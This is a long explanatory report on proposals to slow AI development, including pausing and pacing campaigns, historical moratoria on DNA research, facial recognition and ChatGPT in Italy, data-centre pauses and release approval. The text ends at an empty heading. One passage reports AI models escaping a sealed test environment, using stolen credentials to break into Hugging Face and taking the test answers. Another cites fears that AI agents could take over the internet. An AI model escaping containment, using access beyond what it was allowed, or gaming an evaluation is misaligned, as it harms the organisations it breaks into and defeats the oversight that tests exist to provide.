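# Slowing AI deployment to give time for rules on power and rights

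## What is being slowed, and what the time is for

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately reducing the speed at which companies build, deploy or sell AI models. Proposals range from a worldwide ban on training new models to taxes on using existing ones. Some supporters want to give engineers more time, because they do not yet know how to make very capable models reliably do what people intend. Others want to give legislators and treaty negotiators time to write rules on power and rights, because AI may determine who holds power and whose rights count before such rules exist. Many people want both, and the same slowdown can provide time for both, but writing laws and making models safe take different amounts of time.

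### Four places for a brake

A model acquires its abilities in training, when a company processes vast amounts of data on specialised chips. Training and the research behind it make up AI development. Next usually comes internal deployment, when the company uses the model in its own work to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The model is released when outsiders get access to it, through a paid service or, if it is an open-weight model, as a file that anyone can download and run. Adoption happens as firms, public bodies and individuals gradually start using released AI and reorganise their work around it.

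Governments have different tools for slowing each stage of AI development and use. They can cap the computing power used for training, or impose a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build its successors. They can delay release by requiring tests and a licence, and slow adoption with taxes, liability or a duty on employers to bargain with staff.

Slowing a model's public release need not slow the use of AI inside the company that builds it, as events at OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026. US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That same summer, OpenAI was already running a more capable research prototype internally. During a cybersecurity test, the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of their sealed environment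 and reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and take the answers to the test. A rule about release could not have held the prototype back, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

A ban on training larger models would still allow offices, courts and police forces to adopt existing ones, and for many questions about rights that adoption is what matters. A duty to consult workers slows adoption without restricting laboratories. Over a longer period the stages affect one another, since sales pay for training and internal deployment speeds up research, so slowing release for years would probably slow development too.

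### The argument from time

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. An employer can easily abandon a hiring program in its first month. Five years later, the recruiters have gone, other software depends on the program, and its vendor employs lobbyists. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, applied this "Collingridge dilemma" to AI in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

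Slowing AI is one response to the dilemma. It allows more time for effects to appear before the next model arrives, and it delays dependence. But people learn what a technology does largely by using it, so slowing adoption also delays the evidence. Slowing training instead lets society study the models it already has, while those models become entrenched.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, gives an idea of how much time rules need. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems, some until as late as August 2028.

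Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come out months apart. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol by late July. Even at one new frontier model every four months, sixteen would appear between the proposal and application of a law on the European timetable. Some insiders expect a much faster pace. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse every couple of weeks, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

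Governments can act faster than this comparison suggests. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and the models were off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But Nolan describes the administration's interventions that summer as having few rules and little transparency. Most of the years it takes to make a statute go to consultation, drafting and amendment, which is also when the people it will bind can object. Amodei grants that legislatures are often slow for good reason, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Slowing AI is meant to protect this deliberate kind of rule-making, which an emergency order skips.

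### What the rules would have to settle

Distributing power means, first, spreading the authority to set the terms on which a powerful model runs, which could lie with a few executives, one government or a wider public. Amodei worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have AI entirely to themselves, and cites the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state. Who owns the chips, data centres, models and company shares is a separate question, as is who gains from AI. Amodei fears an economy stuck at very fast growth and very high inequality, and suggests income support or capital accounts for everyone if demand for human labour falls permanently.

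The power to refuse gets less attention, though it may be the easiest to lose. A soldier can disobey an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone force might carry it out. Patients, employees and benefit claimants can refuse an AI system only while they have another way to get treated, hired or paid, and adoption tends to remove those alternatives.

The rights to be protected are more familiar. Privacy is at risk because government agencies can buy personal data from brokers and use AI to infer intimate facts from it. A model that ranks job applicants can violate equal treatment by marking down one group, even if nobody intended it. Fair procedure means that people get reasons for a decision, a hearing and a real chance to answer. To support this, Amodei would give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Surveillance can deter people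 from speaking, and automated filters can remove what they say. Rights at work include some protection against sudden dismissal and a say in how an employer uses AI to supervise staff.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

The first widely known call to slow AI came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew over 33,000 signatures, according to the Longterm Wiki. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write audited safety protocols, and governments to set up regulators quickly. If the laboratories refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a temporary ban. No leading company announced a pause.

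Researchers soon looked for more selective grounds for a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that early calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, and set out a scheme in which the results of such tests would trigger a pause. It cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

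By 2026 the idea had gained support inside AI companies. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described how co-founders and chief scientists now led a campaign once confined to sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres. On 28 July 2026 the campaign published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", with the names of 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. It did not ask anyone to start slowing down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. The signatories were a senior minority, making up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, by a count that Mowshowitz reproduces.

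The statement lists three uses for the time: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. It does not mention ownership, the division of gains or civil rights. Signatories could agree on it partly because it left so much unspecified. One signatory told his followers he would fight a permanent pause, while Carroll could imagine an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger.

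Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, with greater abilities and no better intentions, could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Most of the essay's case for delay concerns making models safe,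 though Amodei adds that society must have a say in how the technology is used and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival laboratory, agreed with Amodei's concerns the same day. President Trump disagreed, saying on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as MPR News reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

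### Four positions

People who want to stop until there is agreement differ over what should count as agreement. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all United Nations members and an international agency that would approve both large training runs and deployments. The ban would end only when developers know how to build such systems safely and the systems are under democratic control, so it would be permanent if nobody solved the safety problem. Narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Demonstrators in London, pictured in Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), wanted a pause until legislation provided safety measures and democratic controls.

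People in this camp also disagree about who should stop first. Some want one company to stop alone and raise the alarm. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making a company stopping alone the main demand. Mowshowitz reviews this dispute in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company halts its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows.

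Supporters of pacing would let frontier AI training continue, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. They include Amodei, Altman and the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), these legislators called on laboratories to agree on a shared pacing framework. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a full pause, which he would back only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Some members of Congress think pacing is too little. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports their demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

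A third group would slow only certain uses. The EU roughly did this by sorting uses of AI according to risk. Amodei also argued for such limits in June, along with safety tests that could block a model's release. He would ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and reward employers for keeping staff, but he wants regulators to approve AI-designed drugs faster. This approach best suits a concern with rights, because people mostly lose rights through particular uses of AI. It does little about the concentration of power inside a company that doesn't release its most capable model.

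Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang oppose slowing, mainly on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, also argued that companies that fear their own models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that their motives include avoiding lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks, MPR News reported. Yet only weeks earlier, the administration had held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

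### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter was mistaken. In his September essay, he writes that a pause then "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

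Pause advocates reply that Amodei would slow AI too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the US lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the edge of a canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, answers the worry about stopping too soon. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. Her argument depends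 on the chance of catastrophe being substantial. A reader who puts that chance very low will give more weight to the cures lost by slowing down. Amodei also gives weight to this loss, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

None of this fully answers the question of what legislators could have done in 2023. Amodei's objection concerns safety research, which needs capable models to study, whereas regulators and courts can start work without them. He also argues that rules written too early target the wrong things. In the June essay, he writes that requirements that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. The AI Act partly supports his argument, since the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared, but they were able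 to add it because a bill was already before them.

The objection is weak for several of the rights at stake. The loophole that lets US agencies buy personal data in bulk is older than today's AI, as Amodei himself points out, and Congress could have closed it without a frontier model. The 2023 letter had a more practical weakness because its six-month pause was about a tenth of the time the AI Act's original timetable allowed between proposal and application. The pause could have produced binding rules only if legislators had worked many times faster than usual, or if governments had extended it.

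## Moratoria, and whether rules followed them

A moratorium is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or once a condition is met. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter never began. But since the 1970s, scientists, governments and companies have halted genetic experiments, new crops, police facial recognition searches, a chatbot and the building of data centres, often to gain time for rules. The most direct evidence on whether delay leads to rules is what legislators and regulators did with that time.

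### The parts of a moratorium

Drafters often define what a moratorium covers by size, because officials can measure it. The data-centre pause that Maine's legislature passed in April 2026 covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, while New York's governor chose 50 megawatts three months later. PauseAI would stop the training of general-purpose models that have more than a trillion parameters, use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or seem likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A numerical limit goes out of date as engineers learn to get more from the same computing power. A limit on abilities stays useful longer, but somebody has to predict a model's abilities before training starts.

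A pause usually starts when a legislature votes for it or an official signs an order. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, dangerous test results would start it, so nobody would bear the burden of a pause before there was evidence of a threat. The weakness is that whoever runs the tests controls whether a pause starts.

How a moratorium ends matters most for rule-making. It can end after a fixed term or when a condition is met, such as a finished study, a new law or a scientific consensus. If there is a condition, someone has to judge whether it has been met. A company that stopped its own sales can restart them whenever it likes, and a regulator can bargain with the company it has stopped. A legislature can repeal its own moratorium by an ordinary vote before the condition is met, so a condition in a statute cannot bind later legislators. But if they do nothing, the moratorium stays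 in force until the condition is met.

### A date or a condition

If legislators do nothing, an activity resumes when a fixed-term moratorium expires, but stays halted under a moratorium that lasts until a set condition is met. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed why such defaults matter in a 1978 model of votes on public spending. Voters in the model choose between a proposal and the level of spending that applies if it fails. The worse that fallback is for them, the more they will accept to avoid it.

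A company that will be free to sell again in January has little reason to accept strict rules in December, and its lobbyists can win by stalling. If the halt lasts until a law passes, the company loses sales every month and has a reason to want a law, even a fairly strict one. But supporters of the halt then already have what they want, so they can win by stalling. This kind of halt produces rules only if both sides prefer some rule to an endless halt.

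A fixed end date also limits the harm from a mistake and gives officials a deadline. Undecided legislators may accept a one-year pause when they would reject an open-ended one.

Some moratorium bills combine a set period with work that officials must finish. A Minnesota bill, summarised in The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026), would have stopped data-centre permits until a year after the state's utility commission delivered a report. An early New York bill went further, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. It required an environmental study, at least 120 days of public comment, nine regional hearings and then regulations, which the state could not issue for at least three years. Under both bills, officials could prolong the halt by leaving the work unfinished.

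### Police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of photographs. Oakland, Boston, Portland in Oregon and several other cities followed by the end of 2020. Campaigners feared mass tracking and pointed to tests in which such software made more errors on women with darker skin. Most of the ordinances were outright bans with no end date or condition for lifting them, though a later council could repeal them.

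New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as murders rose, the council let officers use it to investigate violent crimes, with a supervisor's approval and regular reports. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had also received live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras for two years, which the 2022 ordinance appeared to forbid. San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters let police try out other new surveillance tools for up to a year before the city's legislators approve a policy. The *Post* also found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies, which the city's ban does not cover, to run at least five face searches for them.

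California and Virginia allow a rough comparison between a moratorium that ends on a set date and one that lasts until a law permits the use. In 2019 California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years, starting in January 2020. Bills to extend the ban failed, and it lapsed on 1 January 2023 with no rules to replace it. From July 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the software unless a statute expressly authorised it. Within a year the state had passed such a statute. From July 2022 it let police use systems that scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, for a list of purposes that excluded live tracking in public places. These outcomes fit the argument about defaults, though the two states differ in many other ways. People who wanted a lasting ban did not get one in either state, since Virginia's legislature allowed police use again only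 a year after barring it.

Three companies tried to push Congress to act. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition software for one year, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft then promised not to sell the technology to US police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Congress had not passed such a law by May 2021, when Amazon extended its halt until further notice, and it still had not done so by 2025.

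The halts put little pressure on anyone who could have changed this. Police departments mostly bought from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which kept selling, so few officers needed a statute to get the software back. The promises also covered less than the public might have assumed. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching, and said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not for mass surveillance.

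### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in the country. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. On 11 April it published its terms for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month.

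ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The four-week halt thus led to some specific rights, including for people who had never used ChatGPT.

The Garante could move this fast because it could use the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018, rather than wait for a new one. OpenAI also wanted its Italian users back, and the Garante could both set the terms and decide when the company had met them. The Garante took much longer to decide the hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data at all. It ruled against the company in December 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT came back, and imposed a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

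Some people also got around the halt. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

### Two calls and their lifting conditions

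In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations human rights chief, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. She said facial recognition and similar tools should not be used in public spaces until authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the systems had no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. She also called for a ban on any AI that could not operate in line with human rights law. Bachelet could only recommend these measures, and no country adopted her general moratorium, though the EU later banned certain uses of AI.

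The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

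A government could meet most of Bachelet's conditions by passing laws and auditing its own systems, but no legislature could meet the institute's conditions alone, because scientists would have to solve a technical problem and then agree that they had solved it. Requiring public buy-in would give ordinary people a say over whether anyone builds superintelligence, which is a question of power as much as safety. But the statement doesn't specify how buy-in would be measured, such as by a referendum or a vote in parliament, or who would judge it.

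### Local pauses on data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, so a halt on building data centres limits how much computing power the companies will have later. St Charles, Missouri, paused new ones for a year in August 2025. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, researchers at the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria then in force, in 45 states. Local governments passed 196 of them between June and August.

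One year is the most common length for these pauses, but councils can change the end date and have extended at least 25 of them. Several places in California began with 45-day emergency ordinances and then added months or years. In Edmond, Oklahoma, the council voted 5–0 on 9 November to continue its pause until the end of June 2027, saying it needed more time to study possible rules (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Hunter lists Edmond as one of many places that paused construction with no project pending.

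These pauses have so far delayed little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but only about 2.3 gigawatts, across three projects, were likely to be delayed. That is equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in the United States in 2027, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoria did not apply to nearby projects because of the projects' sites, permits or timing.

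The count leaves out a freeze on permits by the Texas environmental regulator, which could matter far more. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest risk to US construction. Builders have already started about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states, but most of the 62 gigawatts the paper forecasts for 2028 has not begun. A pause that started in 2026 will therefore slow AI about two years later, if at all.

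Local officials want to write rules on zoning, water and energy. Residents complain mainly about electricity bills, water use and costs. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. A few measures do shift some power. In November, voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a vote on any project worth more than $450 million at a former car-industry site, which lets them refuse a building but gives them no influence over what the AI models inside it do.

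Many of the moratoria expire between December 2026 and summer 2027, so it is too early to know how many will lead to permanent rules. Memphis has been drafting permanent rules during its pause. In the November elections, voters elsewhere approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres, some of them outright bans, and rejected all 13 that would have encouraged building.

### State pauses on data centres

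States have found it harder to act than towns. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide data centre moratorium, which would have run until 1 November 2027. Its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, told Bloomberg Government that she wanted to give officials and lawmakers time to consider regulation (*Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a closed mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Developers, chambers of commerce, technology companies, electric utilities and labour unions had opposed similar bills, the Associated Press reported in *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026). Mills did sign a separate law that keeps data centres from receiving certain business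 incentives.

New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June 2026 for data centres above 20 megawatts, along with environmental assessments, new electricity and water rates and labour protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, the law firm Hodgson Russ expected her to veto the bill by the end of the year.

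Hochul's order suspends certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until a state agency finishes a study of their impact. Her press release promised a pause of up to one year, but the order itself has no deadline, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) pointed out the same day. Developers therefore cannot tell whether the pause will end after a year or only when the study is finished. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the order does not affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary state approval may go ahead.

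The study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Other parts of the order concern who pays for the electricity grid and what host towns should get in return. These questions bear on who gains from AI, but the agency could answer all of them without considering surveillance, automated decisions or control over models.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders used the same lever for much larger aims in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March. The bill would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data centre, including projects already under way. It has no end date. The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to achieve three things:

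- The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, to protect safety, jobs, privacy and civil rights, among other things.
- Workers would share in the economic gains, through policies to prevent AI from displacing them and to spread the companies' wealth among the public.
- New data centres would not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They would receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

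One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The United States would stop exporting chips for use in AI to other countries until they had comparable laws.

Of the data-centre measures described here, only the AI Data Center Moratorium Act sets conditions on power and rights for lifting the halt. When he announced the bill, Sanders said that Congress was far behind in understanding AI and that a handful of billionaires should not decide its future (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

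The bill would serve its purpose only indirectly, though. Companies could keep training and selling models with the chips they already have, and police forces and employers could keep adopting them. Investors and builders would lose money, which would give them a reason to bargain over civil rights and wages. Some conditions are also nearly impossible to meet if read literally, since no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. Requiring Congress to end the moratorium expressly partly solves this, because Congress would decide when it had done enough. But a majority that disliked the terms could instead repeal the whole act with the same number of votes.

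The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee, and the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, some House Democrats urged the bill's passage on 17 November, as the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for his own data-centre moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need the signature of President Trump, who wrote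 in August that communities opposing data centres would end up "backwards and poor".

### Two precedents from biology

In a July 1974 letter, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might escape. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

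Scientists appear to have kept to the pause. About 140 of them, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976, almost two years after the letter, and began relaxing them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Congress considered bills to cover private companies but passed none.

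The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Ownership was not on the agenda either, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause.

In July 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months, then extended the pause to about six. A board of residents without expertise in the field heard evidence from both sides, and in February 1977 the city council turned the board's recommendations into an ordinance. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the delay did no obvious lasting harm.

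The European Union's halt on genetically modified crops was longer and more contentious. The EU approved no new ones after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. The EU tightened its approval law in 2001 and adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003. Approvals restarted in May 2004, when the EU allowed a type of modified sweetcorn to be imported as food.

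The governments got the rules they wanted by making them a condition of lifting the halt, and the labels gave shoppers a practical way to refuse genetically modified food. But the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the halt to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. Even under the new rules, several governments kept voting against approvals, and in 2015 the EU let each country ban the growing of crops that the EU had approved.

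### Where the rules came from

Rules mostly followed when the body that imposed the halt could also write the rules, or had a close link to whoever could. Virginia's legislature and the council in Cambridge wrote their own rules. The Garante already had a law to enforce, and Berg's group was advising the agency that paid for the research. Amazon, Microsoft and Bachelet were asking somebody else to legislate, and nobody did. California is the exception, since its legislature had three years to write a rule and let the ban lapse. This pattern fits the cases better than a distinction between halts that end on a set date and halts that end when a condition is met, although the EU and Virginia cases suggest that a condition helps when the people who want to resume need a law to do so.

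About a dozen cases are too few to show that the halts caused the rules. The European Commission proposed tightening the approval law for genetically modified crops in February 1998, before the halt began, so some of the new rules would probably have come anyway. People also remember famous moratoria and forget the ones that quietly lapsed, which makes it seem that rules follow moratoria more often than they do. None of these halts required a company to stop training a frontier model while its rivals continued.

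The cases show that a halt can lead to binding rules, and that the rules tend to be about as broad as the question the halt was meant to answer. The biologists asked about containment, and the rules they got covered that. None of the completed halts changed who owned or controlled the technology. The Sanders bill would try to, but it has not passed.

| Case | Length | Lifting condition | Rule produced | What happened afterwards |
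|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | About 7 months | Better knowledge of hazards, or containment | NIH guidelines, 1976 | NIH relaxed them within a few years; no federal statute |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | About 6 months | None; fixed term, extended | City ordinance, 1977 | Biotechnology firms moved in |
| EU modified crops, 1998–2004 | About 5½ years | Rules on labelling and tracing | Laws of 2001 and 2003 | Trade ruling against the EU; national opt-outs from 2015 |
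| San Francisco face recognition, 2019 | No end date | None | The ban itself | Still in force; police asked outside agencies for searches |
| New Orleans face recognition, 2020 | About 19 months | None | Limited police use, 2022 | Police received live alerts from private cameras |
| California body cameras, 2020 | 3 years | None; fixed term | None | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| Virginia face recognition, 2021 | 1 year | Express authorisation by statute | Accuracy test and list of permitted uses | Police use resumed in July 2022 |
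| IBM, 2020 | No end date | None | None | Face-matching contract in Britain, 2023 |
| Amazon, 2020 | 1 year, then open-ended | None; hoped for action by Congress | None by 2025 | Specialist firms kept selling |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Open-ended | National law grounded in human rights | None by 2025 | Specialist firms kept selling |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | Notices, right to object, age checks | Terms for one company under existing law | €15 million fine, December 2024 |
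| Local data-centre pauses, 2025–26 | Usually 1 year | Usually none; fixed term | Some drafts, such as in Memphis | Many expire by summer 2027 |
| Maine data centres, 2026 | Never began | None; fixed term to November 2027 | Separate limit on business incentives | Governor vetoed the pause |
| New York data centres, 2026 | Up to 1 year by the press release; no limit in the order | Completed impact study | None yet | Study under way |
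| Sanders bill, 2026 | Not in force | Laws on product approval, shared gains and data centres | None | Awaiting action in Congress |

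## Approval before release and rollout in stages

An approval rule holds back each new AI model until somebody has checked it, whereas a moratorium stops a whole activity. Governments have long required this kind of approval for medicines and airliners. The delay lasts as long as the checks, so a safe model may be delayed only a few weeks, while a dangerous one may never be released. Approval often comes with a staged rollout, in which a few users get a model first and others get it after further checks.

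As with moratoria, the effect of an approval rule depends a lot on what happens if officials do nothing. A slow regulator keeps a model off the market if the company needs a licence before release, but not if the company may release it once a deadline has passed.

### The steps of a gated release

Legislators usually decide which models the rule covers by setting thresholds for computing power and company size, which officials can check from invoices and accounts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, used the same revenue threshold for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI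 Goes Federal* adds that a company needed revenue of more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer. A company below that threshold could have built a dangerous model without any check.

Evaluators then test the model on dangerous tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and compare the results with those of older models and human experts. They also look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and the developer's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

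The developer, a private verifier or a government agency judges the results, depending on the rule. In the United States the agency would usually be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so whoever judges the results has to decide how much risk to accept.

A model that passes goes first to a small group, often security firms or researchers the developer knows by name. Their logs and complaints provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because users try things the testers did not think of. The developer, or a regulator with the power to decide, then chooses whether to admit more users or give the model more tools.

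Checks continue after general release. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that staff can investigate misuse, which somewhat reduces users' privacy. If monitoring uncovers a serious danger, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so its last chance to withhold those models is before publication.

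### Staged release by companies

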